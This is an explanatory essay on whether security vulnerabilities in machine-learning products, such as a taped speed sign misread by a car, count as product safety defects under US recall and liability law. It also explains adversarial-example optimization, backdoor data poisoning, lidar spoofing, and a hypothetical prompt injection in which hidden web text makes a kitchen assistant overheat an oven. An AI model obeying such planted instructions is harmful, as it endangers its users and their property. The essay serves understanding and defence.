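# Whether security vulnerabilities in machine-learning products count as product safety defects

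## What vulnerabilities, hazards and defects are

Cars, medical devices, robots and household appliances increasingly rely on machine learning, which is software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. This software makes mistakes on its own, but people can also cause mistakes deliberately by altering what the product sees or hears, tampering with the examples it learned from, or breaking into its computer. If the product moves, heats something or delivers medication, a mistake caused this way can injure someone. Weaknesses that make this possible concern both product safety law and computer security, and lawyers, regulators and engineers disagree about how to treat them.

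A hypothetical case illustrates the disagreement. A car's driver-assistance system reads speed-limit signs through a camera and adjusts the car's speed to match. On a road with a limit of 30 miles per hour, someone has stuck a short strip of tape on the sign. A person driving past would still read 30, but the car's machine-learning model reads 80, and the car speeds up. Is the car defective, even though nobody has broken into it, no part has failed, and the software runs exactly as released?

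Some would call such a vulnerability a safety defect. A model that misreads a 30 speed limit sign as an 80 because of a piece of tape is dangerous whoever applied the tape, and the maker has to fix it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for road vehicles, came close to this position in an enforcement bulletin (NHTSA, 2016). It wrote that vulnerabilities in automated safety technology are safety-related defects when they pose an unreasonable risk, though the bulletin lacks the force of law and left cybersecurity to later guidance. Others would say that the car is not defective and the person who applied the tape is at fault. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) point out in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* that prosecutors might even bring a hacking charge. They could argue that stickers on a stop sign transmit code that damages a computer, in this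 case the car. A third group would agree that the maker has a weakness to manage, but would manage it under cybersecurity law. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) lean this way in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. They would extend cybersecurity law to flaws in AI systems before writing separate rules for them, while accepting that product liability already applies to some degree.

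### Three words that are easy to confuse

A vulnerability is a condition in a system that lets someone break its security policy, whether or not anyone has done so. Musser and colleagues use a definition of this kind from CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that works on software flaws. Under this definition, the policy may be implicit. For example, carmakers don't write down that strangers must not be able to change a car's speed by putting tape on speed signs, but everyone involved would agree to the rule. A vulnerability may also come from a design decision, so a system can be vulnerable without containing a bug. The definition is hard to apply in some cases. Sunglasses make a face harder for a recognition system to identify, but it is hard to tell whether the wearer is attacking the system or only blocking the sun.

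A hazard is a state of a product that can lead to injury or damage. In this example, the hazard is the car travelling at 80 where the limit is 30. Hazards don't depend on intent, so this one is the same whether the cause is tape on the sign, mud on the sign or a driver pressing the accelerator too hard.

A safety defect is a flaw that makes a product less safe than the law requires, and so can trigger a recall or liability. Not every danger is a defect, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019), the US agency for household goods, illustrates with a knife and a kite. A knife can injure badly, but its sharp blade is not a defect, because the sharpness makes it useful. A kite made of electrically conductive material has a design defect if it is long enough to tangle in power lines while still within reach of the ground, even though the material adds to its beauty. The sign reader is more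 like the kite, which is harmless in an empty field and becomes deadly only because of something outside the product. The comparison has limits, since the kite's danger does not involve an attacker, and the Commission confines its criteria to its own statute, which does not cover cars.

Small changes to the case show that vulnerabilities, hazards and defects can occur separately. If the camera feeds only a trip log, tape still fools the model, so the vulnerability remains. But a wrong number in the log doesn't affect how the car moves, so there is neither a hazard nor a safety defect. If there is no tape and the driver presses the pedal until the car reaches 80, there is a hazard without a vulnerability. There is probably no defect either, since products that operate exactly as they should can also injure people, as Open Casebook's *Products Liability* notes. A defect without a vulnerability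 or hazard is harder to find, because the law ties safety defects to risk. The closest example is a car parked in a garage whose manual leaves out a warning the driver needs. Nobody can exploit the manual and the parked car is not in a dangerous state, but the omission may already be a defect.

In the original case the vulnerability and the hazard are both plain. The argument is about the defect.

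### Where the word "defect" has consequences

In a recall, a manufacturer must notify owners of a safety defect and remedy it. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the regulator publishes an initial decision, then hears from the manufacturer and other interested parties, and only then may order the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the defect at no charge. Even without an order, the manufacturer must do both once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety.

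To order a recall over a defect, NHTSA must show that the defect exists and relates to motor vehicle safety, which the U.S. Code defines in terms of unreasonable risk of accidents, injury and death. NHTSA reads the case law as allowing two ways to prove a defect. It can show a more than trivial number of failures in normal use or foreseeable abuse, or, where engineers know the root cause, it can prove the defect without a record of failures. The second way suits the sign reader, because a test track and some tape are enough to show what goes wrong. Risk is judged by future harm, so a recall can come before anyone is injured. Usually the agency must expect a non-negligible number of crashes or injuries, but for a grave hazard a very small number may be enough. Courts have treated some defects that cause loss of control as safety-related regardless of how many accidents were likely, though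 it is debatable whether a surge that the driver can stop by braking counts as loss of control.

Product liability is a manufacturer's duty to compensate people harmed by its defective products, often without proof of fault. Suppose the car hits a cyclist while accelerating to 80. Under one of California's model jury instructions, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the cyclist must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the car, that the car did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected, that the cyclist was harmed, and that the car's failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The jury decides about this one crash and does not predict how the whole fleet will perform. The carmaker cannot end the case by showing that the car met every federal safety standard, because the U.S. Code provides that compliance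 does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, which is the law judges develop through cases.

The remaining setting is market access, where the issue is whether a product meets written requirements. The U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2010) chapter provides for certification of compliance and prohibits the manufacture, sale and import of vehicles that do not comply. To keep the car off the market, an official must therefore name a standard that it fails, whether or not accidents have happened or are expected. If no standard covers altered signs, the car's response to the tape does not prevent its sale. The regulator may still order a recall, because its power over defects does not depend on a standard. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, so the maker must show compliance from the start.

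### How American courts decide whether a product is defective

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of judge-made law, sorts product defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. The sign reader hardly fits this definition, because every car of the line carries the same model and misreads the tape in the same way. It would fit better if someone had tampered with the training data, since the finished model would then arguably differ from the one the maker meant to build. A product has a warning defect when it is not reasonably safe without reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The cyclist could argue that the manual should have told drivers to watch for misread signs,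 but that argument works only if a driver who had read the warning would have braked in time. The remaining category is the design defect, which exists under the Restatement when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.

This is a form of the risk-utility test, in which a jury weighs the danger of a design against the cost of a safer one. The Supreme Court of California set out the factors in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), a case about a worker who leaped from a lifting machine and was then hit by falling lumber. Jurors may consider the gravity and likelihood of the danger, and the mechanical feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. For the sign, the danger is grave and its likelihood is unknown. An alternative design could check the camera against a stored map and keep the car from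 going from 30 to 80 until the driver confirms. That should be cheap in a car that already carries maps, but maps go out of date, and drivers may soon learn to confirm without looking.

Much depends on who has to prove that a design is defective. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a legal textbook, reports that the Restatement is controversial partly because it appears to make the injured person prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, defend this requirement, which they helped to draft, as the majority position in American courts. In California, by contrast, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Supreme Court of California reasoned that evidence about feasibility and cost is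 technical and mostly held by the manufacturer. That reasoning seems even stronger for a learned model, because a cyclist cannot inspect its training data and test results unless the maker hands them over.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. (European law starts from a similar idea, the safety that people have a right to expect.) An ordinary driver surely expects a car not to accelerate to 80 past a sign that plainly reads 30. The carmaker would reply that ordinary drivers don't know how well a neural network ought to withstand tampering. That reply matters in California, where, according to the Judicial Council of California, the judge must first decide whether consumers can form minimum safety expectations about the product in the circumstances of its failure. A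 product's complexity alone does not rule out such expectations. The outcome may well depend on whether the judge thinks of the failure as "the car sped up" or as "the classifier was not robust."

Henderson and Twerski do not think consumer expectations can work as a test on their own. California uses them as one of two alternative tests, and a design that passes one can still fail the other, so a product can be defective even if consumers expect little of it. The court in *Barker* recalled an earlier case in which a jury could find a power mower with an unguarded hole defective, even though anyone could see the hole. By the same reasoning, the sign reader could still be defective even if the public had grown used to erratic driver assistance.

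Both tests serve strict liability, under which a maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all possible care. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so it depends on the maker's conduct. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), jurors balance what the maker knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. Suppose the carmaker tested its sign reader against every published trick, and this use of tape was new. A jury could well find it not negligent and still find the design defective, because in strict liability jurors judge the product with hindsight. Suppose instead that its engineers had read about tape on signs and never tested for it. The cyclist then also has a negligence claim, but under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025)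 must also prove that the defect was due to the maker's negligence.

In design cases, strict liability and negligence overlap because jurors weigh much the same evidence under either, and one California appeals court has said that the claims merge. *Barker* treated them as separate, but added that strict liability does not make the manufacturer an insurer against every injury. Negligence also requires a benchmark for what a careful company does. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues found no established industry practice for protecting against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, as with the tape, to make a learned model give the wrong output.

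### Why physical harm is the dividing line

The Restatement covers harm to persons or property, and recall law covers accidents, injury and death. A leak of personal data usually causes none of these, and people who sue over one face obstacles that the cyclist would not. One is the economic-loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. Another is standing, the requirement in US federal courts that a plaintiff show an actual or imminent injury. Musser and colleagues observe that, with hurdles like these, courts almost never rule clearly on liability for security failings. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has brought many cases over poorly protected customer data, but it relies on its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, and the reach of that power is uncertain.

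Courts recognize a cyclist's broken leg as an injury, so the few data-leak cases are a poor guide to how a court would treat the sign reader. Leaks of personal data are a separate problem with its own law.

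## How attacks change what a machine-learning product does

A strip of tape on a speed limit sign can make a car's sign reader output 80 instead of 30. The reader receives the camera's picture as a grid of numbers. A grayscale picture 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, for example, consists of 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The simplest kind of model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A sign reader computes one score for each speed limit it covers and sends the limit with the highest score to the speed control.

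The weights come from training. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), an essay by legal scholars and computer scientists, divides machine learning into training, which produces a model from available data, and inference, in which the finished model handles new data. To train the sign reader, developers collect pictures of signs and label each one with the right number. A program runs the pictures through the model, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds the loss is small, and the developers install the model in the car.

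A deep learning model does the same in many layers. An early layer may pick out edges, later layers combine them into shapes, and the last layer produces the scores. Nobody specifies what a 3 looks like, so training settles on whatever patterns separate the examples, which may be quite different from the ones people rely on. Calo and colleagues imagine a model whose training and test pictures contain only blue flowers. It may learn to classify blue objects as flowers, and it will score well until someone tests it on a red flower. Engineers can print out all the weights of a deep model, but they can't tell from them what any one layer contributes to the output.

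### Finding the change that fools the model

Training keeps the pictures fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can turn this around by keeping the weights fixed and changing the picture to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as an optimization problem, which in simplified notation is:

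maximize L(x + d, y), where no entry of d is larger than e in either direction

Here x is the original picture, y is the correct label (30), and L is the loss. The attacker chooses d, a list of changes with one number for each pixel, and e is the most any pixel may change. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the picture of a 30 with a picture of an 80, which would show nothing about the model.

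Nobody can try every combination of changes to 10,000 pixels, but an attacker can calculate the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss and how strongly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a one-step method that changes every pixel by the full amount e in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues take many smaller steps and bring the picture back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside. They ran this search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures, and for each picture it ended at nearly the same loss every time, so an attacker of those networks doesn't need a lucky starting point. The experiment does not rule out rare changes that are worse than any the search finds, so a carmaker whose engineers search and find nothing still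 can't be sure that no harmful change exists.

An attack using the formula above succeeds if it causes any wrong answer. If the car reads 20 instead of 30, it slows down and annoys the drivers behind it. An attacker who wants the car to read 80 would instead look for the change that minimizes the loss for the label 80. This is called a targeted attack. Which wrong answer the attacker causes can matter a lot for a product that acts on the physical world, because its mistakes can range from harmless to fatal.

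Calculating a gradient requires the weights, which a carmaker may well keep secret. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls attacks with full knowledge of the system white-box and attacks with little or none black-box. A black-box attacker can submit pictures and estimate from the outputs which changes help. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries. Alternatively, the attacker can train a similar model, find a change that fools it and hope that the change also fools the real product. Calo and colleagues caution that changes that transfer between models are generally larger, so people might notice them. This matters less on a road, because drivers are used to scratched and dirty signs.

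### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, a simple model that multiplies and adds, to explain how a change too small to see can alter the output. For the 10,000-pixel picture, subtracting the score for 30 from the score for 80 gives a combined score, and the model outputs 80 when that score is positive. In this example, the weights behind the combined score have an average absolute value of 0.01, and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01. An ordinary digital image stores 255 steps of brightness, so each pixel changes by about two and a half steps, which nobody would see.

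The attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the ones with negative weights, so every pixel pushes the score upward. The average push is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is far too little to matter. But there are 10,000 of them:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the original sign has a combined score of −0.6, the altered one has a score of 0.4, and the output changes from 30 to 80. The score shifts further as the number of pixels grows, even though each pixel changes no more than before. A higher-resolution camera therefore doesn't solve the problem, and could make it worse if the average weight stays the same.

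Random noise also brightens some pixels and darkens others, but without regard to the weights, so most of the effects on the score cancel. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, random changes of 0.01 per pixel typically shift the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A sign reader can therefore do well on thousands of grainy pictures and still fail against a deliberate change. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, the networks still misread 86 to 90 percent of adversarial examples, about the same as the 89 percent for a network trained without noise.

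An attack on a linear model that distinguishes 3s from 7s raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. The attack changed pixels by a quarter of the brightness range, which was easy to see, though people could still read the digits. In a linear model, the effects of pixel changes add up, so the large change per pixel is consistent with these images having only 784 pixels.

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the explanation applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that real networks behaved less linearly along the path from a normal picture to its adversarial version than along a random path, which contradicts the explanation. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possibility, that models rely on features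 of a picture that don't match human perception. The worked example is therefore exact for a linear model but only a rough guide to the sign reader. The researchers disagree about the cause, but none of them doubts that deep networks can be fooled.

### Attacks that survive distance, angle and light

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can set every pixel of the image in the car's computer. Someone with a roll of tape can change only the sign itself. As the car approaches, the sign fills more of the camera's pixels and the viewing angle changes, and the sun may be behind the sign. A pattern tuned pixel by pixel then no longer lines up with the model's weights, so its effects on the model's output begin to cancel, as those of random noise do. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier printed examples still worked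 when photographed nearly straight on with a phone, but failed once the viewpoint varied.

Their solution was to put the changes of view into the optimization. They looked for a change that works on average over many views of the same object:

maximize the average, over views t, of log P(target | t(x + d))

Each t is a simulated view, which might rotate, shrink or darken the picture or add camera noise, and P is the probability the model assigns to the output the attacker wants. A penalty keeps the altered object looking like the original. At every step the program draws a batch of random views, 40 at a time for solid objects, calculates how to change the pattern so that it works better in each, and moves the pattern in the average direction. Details that help in most views build up, while those that help at only one distance or in one kind of light tend to average out.

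Athalye and colleagues tested whether a physical attack survives a change of viewpoint. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make an image classifier output "rifle," then photographed it 100 times from a wide range of viewpoints. The classifier output "rifle" for 82 photographs, another wrong answer for 16 and "turtle" for only 2. It labeled a printed baseball, patterned to be classified as an espresso, as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. It identified the same objects correctly every time when they lacked the pattern. This is good evidence that physical attacks can survive a change of viewpoint, but it comes from two objects and one classifier whose weights the researchers had. A car photographs each sign repeatedly as it approaches. If its software uses the most frequent reading, an attack that works in 82 percent of pictures would succeed, but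 one that works in 10 percent would fail.

An attack that has to work across a wider range of views generally has to make a larger change. Tape does this by completely changing a small part of the sign and leaving the rest alone. The attacker now limits the area of the change, but not how much the pixels within it change. Drivers can see the tape but don't find it suspicious.

Attacking a complete product can be harder than attacking a classifier, since the car must first find the sign in the scene. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attack on an object detector has to work across several candidate boxes of different sizes. But attackers may not need any mathematics, and someone with tape and access to a car might find a working attack by trial and error. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are web pages that imitate real ones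 to steal passwords. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization.

### Attacks through training data, sensors and text

Changing what the camera photographs is only one way to attack a learned model. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage when the attack takes place, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and what the attacker knows. The 2025 edition of their classification is the latest final version. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on November 9, 2026, that focuses on agentic systems, which carry out tasks on their own. Comments on the draft are due by December 18.

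The risk of injury depends mostly on the attacker's goal. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the model produce a chosen output, as with the tape. An availability attack stops the model from working properly or in time. Some availability attacks use inputs that take unusually long to process, and a pedestrian detector that is two seconds late is about as useful as one that is wrong. Privacy attacks extract training data or information about the model. They do not injure anyone directly, but an attacker who reconstructs the model can use the copy to design adversarial examples.

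Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, suppose a factory robot arm is designed to stop when its camera detects a person nearby. Before training, an attacker adds pictures of workers wearing an orange badge, labeled "empty floor." The model learns to associate the badge with empty floor, so the arm hits a worker wearing one, although it still stops for everyone else. Vassilev and colleagues call this backdoor poisoning, because the attacker plants a trigger in the training data and later shows it to the product.

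Backdoors are hard to detect because the model works normally when the trigger is absent. Cruder poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which developers can usually spot in its accuracy figures. In the badge case, the accuracy figures look fine unless somebody tests with an orange badge. The attacker may not need to break into the manufacturer's computers. Publishers of large datasets may provide only a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The manufacturer might also start from a model that someone else trained, and researchers have shown that a backdoor in such a model can survive the buyer's further training.

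Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor false signals. A lidar unit, for example, measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. Light travels about one foot per nanosecond, so an echo after 100 nanoseconds, out and back, means a surface is about 50 feet away. If a pulse from another laser arrives at that moment, the unit can report an obstacle on an empty road. A driverless shuttle bus might then brake hard, which is normally the cautious choice, and passengers standing in the aisle would fall and be injured.

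Machine learning plays a smaller part in this attack than in the others. Vassilev and colleagues restrict their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learned models, but a false echo could just as well stop a shuttle whose obstacle detector followed hand-written rules. The learned model becomes important when the attacker needs the false echoes to be mistaken for a particular object, such as a pedestrian.

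Prompt injection affects products built on language models, which take in and produce text. In a hypothetical case, a kitchen assistant can look things up online and control the oven. Its owner asks it to summarize a recipe. The web page contains an instruction, in letters too pale to see, to set the oven to its highest temperature and leave it on overnight. The assistant sends the command, and a pan left in the oven catches fire.

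The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs a user's input as commands. They distinguish direct attacks, in which users try to get around a system's restrictions, from indirect ones like the recipe, in which a third party plants the text and the user is often the victim. Either kind would do little physical harm if the model could only write a summary, but becomes dangerous when the model is connected to the oven.

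### Tricking a product and breaking into it

In an intrusion, the attacker gains access to the product's computer or network, perhaps with a stolen password or through a programming error. An intruder in the car's computer could command a speed of 80 without involving the sign reader, even on a road with no signs. Calo and colleagues distinguish breaking into a computer from "tricking", or manipulating, the model that controls it. (Whether tricking legally counts as hacking is a separate question.) Tape on a sign reaches the model through the camera, the same way as any other image, and leaves the car's software unchanged.

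The attacks differ in what the attacker must reach and in how long the danger lasts:

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Access to the product's computer | How long the danger lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The scene in front of the camera | Not needed | Until someone removes the tape |
| Data poisoning | The training data or its sources | Not needed | Until the maker replaces the model in every unit |
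| Sensor spoofing | A position from which signals reach the sensor | Not needed | As long as the false signal continues |
| Prompt injection | Text that the product will read | Not needed | As long as the text is part of what the model reads |
| Intrusion | The product's computer or network | Needed | Until someone undoes the intruder's changes |

Passwords, encryption and signed software updates help against intruders, but a car that has all of them will still misread the sign. A programming error is usually in particular lines of code, which a programmer can correct, but Musser and colleagues trace the vulnerabilities of learned models to a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. There may therefore be no line to correct, and a fix can mean retraining the model.

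The distinction is less clear in practice. Calo and colleagues cite work in which an attacker with full access to a finished model built a trigger into it without controlling the training data. An intruder could do this, but so could a dishonest supplier. An intruder might also alter the pictures between the camera and the model, with control over single pixels that a person with tape doesn't have. After a crash, it may be hard to tell what happened. An intruder may leave traces in the car's records, but tape can be gone by the next morning, and the only evidence might then be the camera's pictures, if the car kept them.

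### From altered input to injury

A wrong output does not hurt anyone by itself. Musser and colleagues use "model" for the learned parameters alone and "system" for the parameters and everything around them, including sensors, logical rules and hardware. An altered sign leads to an injury only if the model gives a wrong output, nothing else in the system catches it, the product acts on it unsafely, no human steps in, and somebody is in the way.

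To cause harm, the output must be wrong in a dangerous direction, and the error must usually last more than an instant. If a system reads a speed-limit sign as 30 twenty times and as 80 once, the 80 may never reach the speed control.

Next, any cross-check must fail or be missing. Ignoring readings that the model itself marks as doubtful would give the car only weak protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one of their digit-recognition networks, its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 percent. A different source of information is more promising. Calo and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car whose camera misreads a stop sign might still identify it by lidar. Lidar would probably help less with the speed sign, because it mainly measures distance and shape, and the tape changes only the number. A stored map with speed limits would help more. A second camera with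 a similar model might not help at all, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

The wrong output must then lead to an unsafe action, and it would not if the camera only supplied data to a trip log. Limits on what the product can do, such as an oven that switches itself off after two hours, also reduce the damage the kitchen assistant can do.

A person may still be able to correct what the product does. The driver can brake, but at 30 miles per hour a car covers 66 feet in one and a half seconds, and this one is speeding up while the driver works out what is happening. Correction is even harder in the other examples, because the shuttle has no driver, the oven's owner is asleep, and the worker beside the robot arm may not be able to reach the emergency stop.

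Finally, someone has to be in harm's way for the attack to cause injury. If the car reaches 80 on an empty road and the driver brakes, nobody is hurt.

Some invented figures show how these conditions combine. Suppose the tape produces a steady reading of 80 on four out of five passes. Cross-checks miss half of those readings, the car accelerates in 90 percent of the missed cases, the driver reacts too late in 30 percent of those, and a cyclist is ahead in 5 percent of the cases left. The chance of an injury on any one pass is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0054, or about one in 185. This is far lower than the chance that the attack fools the model, but the tape stays on the sign, so every passing car of the same line runs the same risk.

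Each percentage applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step, and the steps can depend on one another. The percentages can also depend on the attacker. Mud lands on signs more or less at random, but a person with tape can choose the sign next to a school and put the tape up just before classes end. If that raises the chance that someone is in the way from 5 to 50 percent, the risk rises from one in 185 to about one in 19.

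## The view that a flaw able to injure people is a safety defect

People who call the sign reader defective argue that a crash at 80 miles per hour does the cyclist the same harm whether mud or tape caused the misreading. They add that only the carmaker can change how every car of that model reads signs. The person who applied the tape may well deserve punishment, but an arrest leaves the weakness in all the other cars.

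Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02 gives the fullest legal version of this argument. In it, NHTSA said that a vulnerability in automated safety technology is a defect if it poses an unreasonable risk. The agency relied on the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 and on cases between the government and General Motors in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Lawyers call the three most important cases *Wheels*, *Carburetors* and *Pitman Arms*, after the parts that failed.

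### From software to a recall

The Safety Act applies to vehicles and their equipment, so the first step is to show that software is equipment. Congress defined equipment to include any system, part or component of a vehicle as originally manufactured. NHTSA reads this as covering programs, code, data and later updates. The inclusion of data matters because a learned model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers and not instructions. The definition doesn't mention software, and some companies and groups that commented on the bulletin questioned whether it qualifies. But the sign reader comes with the car and sets its speed, so it is hard to see how it could fall outside "any system." An app on the driver's phone would be a harder case.

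The next step is to show a defect. The Act defines "defect" circularly, as including any defect in performance, construction, a component or material, so judges had to decide what the word means. They did so in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*. About 200,000 GM pickup trucks had a type of three-piece wheel that could break suddenly. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 broken wheels. GM blamed overloading, as many owners had put heavy campers on their trucks, and argued that a wheel is defective only if it fails within the manufacturer's limits. At the other extreme, the trial judge had held that a large number of failures proves a defect whatever the cause.

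The appeals court rejected both positions. It held that a vehicle is defective when more than a trivial number of failures occur in normal operation. Normal operation includes reasonably foreseeable abuse by owners, but failures from ordinary age and wear don't count. The government does not have to explain why the part breaks. The manufacturer can defend itself by proving that owners abused the vehicle in ways the company could not reasonably have foreseen. The court sent the case back for a trial on that point.

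*Wheels* helps the cyclist's side because the judges looked at how people really drive and required a margin of safety that allowed for it. GM itself had designed the wheel to take a 15 percent overload. A sign reader that works only on clean, undamaged signs has no comparable margin.

There may be no record of a crash at an altered sign, so the case against the sign reader depends on NHTSA's other way to prove a defect, which is to show a known root cause without any failures. This method has weaker support than the bulletin suggests. In the passage of *Wheels* that NHTSA cites, the judges said that the government does not need an engineering finding, but they did not say that such a finding can replace evidence of failures.

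The view has better support in the 1966 Act, which let the government find defects through testing and research as well as from reports. Judge Leventhal, who wrote *Wheels*, said in a later opinion that tests can identify a defect if they show that failure is likely under circumstances that drivers normally encounter. Testing on a track can show that the tape works, but not that drivers normally encounter such tape.

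It is also unclear what a "root cause" is in a learned model. Engineers can make the sign reader fail on demand without knowing which weights are responsible. NHTSA could avoid this difficulty by looking at the whole system. The root cause would then be that the car acts on one camera reading without checking it, which engineers can see from the design.

### How few injuries are too many

The remaining step is to show an unreasonable risk. To judge that risk by future harm, NHTSA relies mainly on the D.C. Circuit's decision in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Carburetors*. Some Chevrolets and Buicks from 1965 and 1966 had a small metal plug in the carburetor that could come loose and let gasoline spill onto the engine. Owners had reported at least 665 fires. By the time of the lawsuit, many of the cars were off the road, and a GM expert predicted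 between less than one and three further injuries. GM argued that the risk was too small to be unreasonable.

The judges accepted GM's numbers for the sake of argument and still ruled that it had to notify owners. They reasoned that the Act's purpose is to prevent serious injuries, and that even an "exceedingly small" number was too large for a danger as grave as a sudden engine fire. They also had reason to distrust forecasts, because the agency had decided against notifying owners in 1970 largely on the basis of GM's prediction that failures would fall sharply, and that prediction was wrong.

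A car that accelerates to 80 in a 30 zone is probably about as dangerous as an engine fire, so the court's reasoning applies well to the severity of the harm. It applies less well to the certainty, because GM had conceded that the carburetors were defective and nobody disputed that more of them would catch fire. The court also tied its conclusion to "the context of this case." The decision therefore supports NHTSA once the agency has established a defect and knows that some harm will follow, but it doesn't establish either point for the sign reader.

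The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*, concerns defects that make a driver lose control. The pitman arm is a steering part, and in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs it could snap. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for those of adjacent years. Its expert calculated that the roughly 40,000 cars still in use would cause one incapacitating injury and one lesser injury before they were all off the road, with less than a 1 percent chance of a death. GM won at trial based on this analysis. The appeals court reversed, holding that the risk was unreasonable because the arms had broken on the road and drivers lose control when they break.

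NHTSA also quotes a broader statement from Judge Leventhal's partial dissent in the case, that a systematic defect in a particular class of vehicles is on its face an unreasonable risk. That would cover the sign reader, which makes the same mistake in every car of the line. Leventhal let the manufacturer rebut this presumption, however, for example by showing that the failure happens only where it is harmless. The bulletin doesn't mention at that point that the quote comes from a partial dissent. This error probably does little to weaken NHTSA's position, because the majority agreed with much of his opinion and was more favorable to the government than he was, as he wanted a new trial.

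Cost also limits the argument. In *Wheels*, the judges read "unreasonable" as calling for a commonsense balance of safety and expense, and said manufacturers need not build vehicles that never fail. A carmaker is therefore unlikely to lose merely because some pattern can fool its camera. The government would have a stronger case if it showed that this particular tape causes this surge and that the carmaker could prevent it at a reasonable cost.

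### The five factors that NHTSA dropped

The draft bulletin that NHTSA (2016) published for comment in April dealt with attackers directly. It included a malicious cybersecurity attack among its examples of harm, next to fire and stalling. It also listed five factors for deciding whether a cybersecurity vulnerability poses an unreasonable risk and is therefore a defect. NHTSA never applied them to an altered sign, but they are easy to apply:

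| Factor in the April draft | The strip of tape |
|---|---|
| Time since someone discovered the vulnerability | Starts when someone first finds that the tape works |
| Expertise needed to exploit it | High to find the pattern, almost none to copy it |
| Access to knowledge of how the system works | Unnecessary once a photograph of the tape is public |
| Window of opportunity | Any time the sign is unattended |
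| Equipment needed | A roll of tape |

After publication, nearly every factor suggests that an attack is probable. The factors point less strongly to an attack that uses false laser echoes to stop a shuttle bus, because the attacker needs special equipment, some knowledge of the sensor, and a place to stand as the bus passes. The factors therefore separate weaknesses that anyone could exploit from those that are mostly of interest to researchers. NHTSA did not say how to weigh them, or whether a long time since discovery counts against the maker. It presumably does, since the maker has had longer to fix the flaw and others have had longer to learn how to exploit it.

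The draft did not require an actual attack. NHTSA wrote that "it is foreseeable that hackers will try to exploit cybersecurity vulnerabilities," and that confirmed incidents would only strengthen the case. It gave the example of a flaw in an entry point, such as Wi-Fi, that gives a remote intruder access to the brakes, steering or accelerator.

NHTSA removed all of this from the final text of September 2016. It explained that some commenters had asked for more review of software and cybersecurity issues, so it would limit the bulletin to automated safety technologies and address cybersecurity in "future interpretations and guidance." It added that cybersecurity remained within its authority. One sentence still seems to concern attackers. Under it, if a maker fails to provide secure updates to a software system and a safety risk results, NHTSA may treat that risk as a defect that requires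 a recall.

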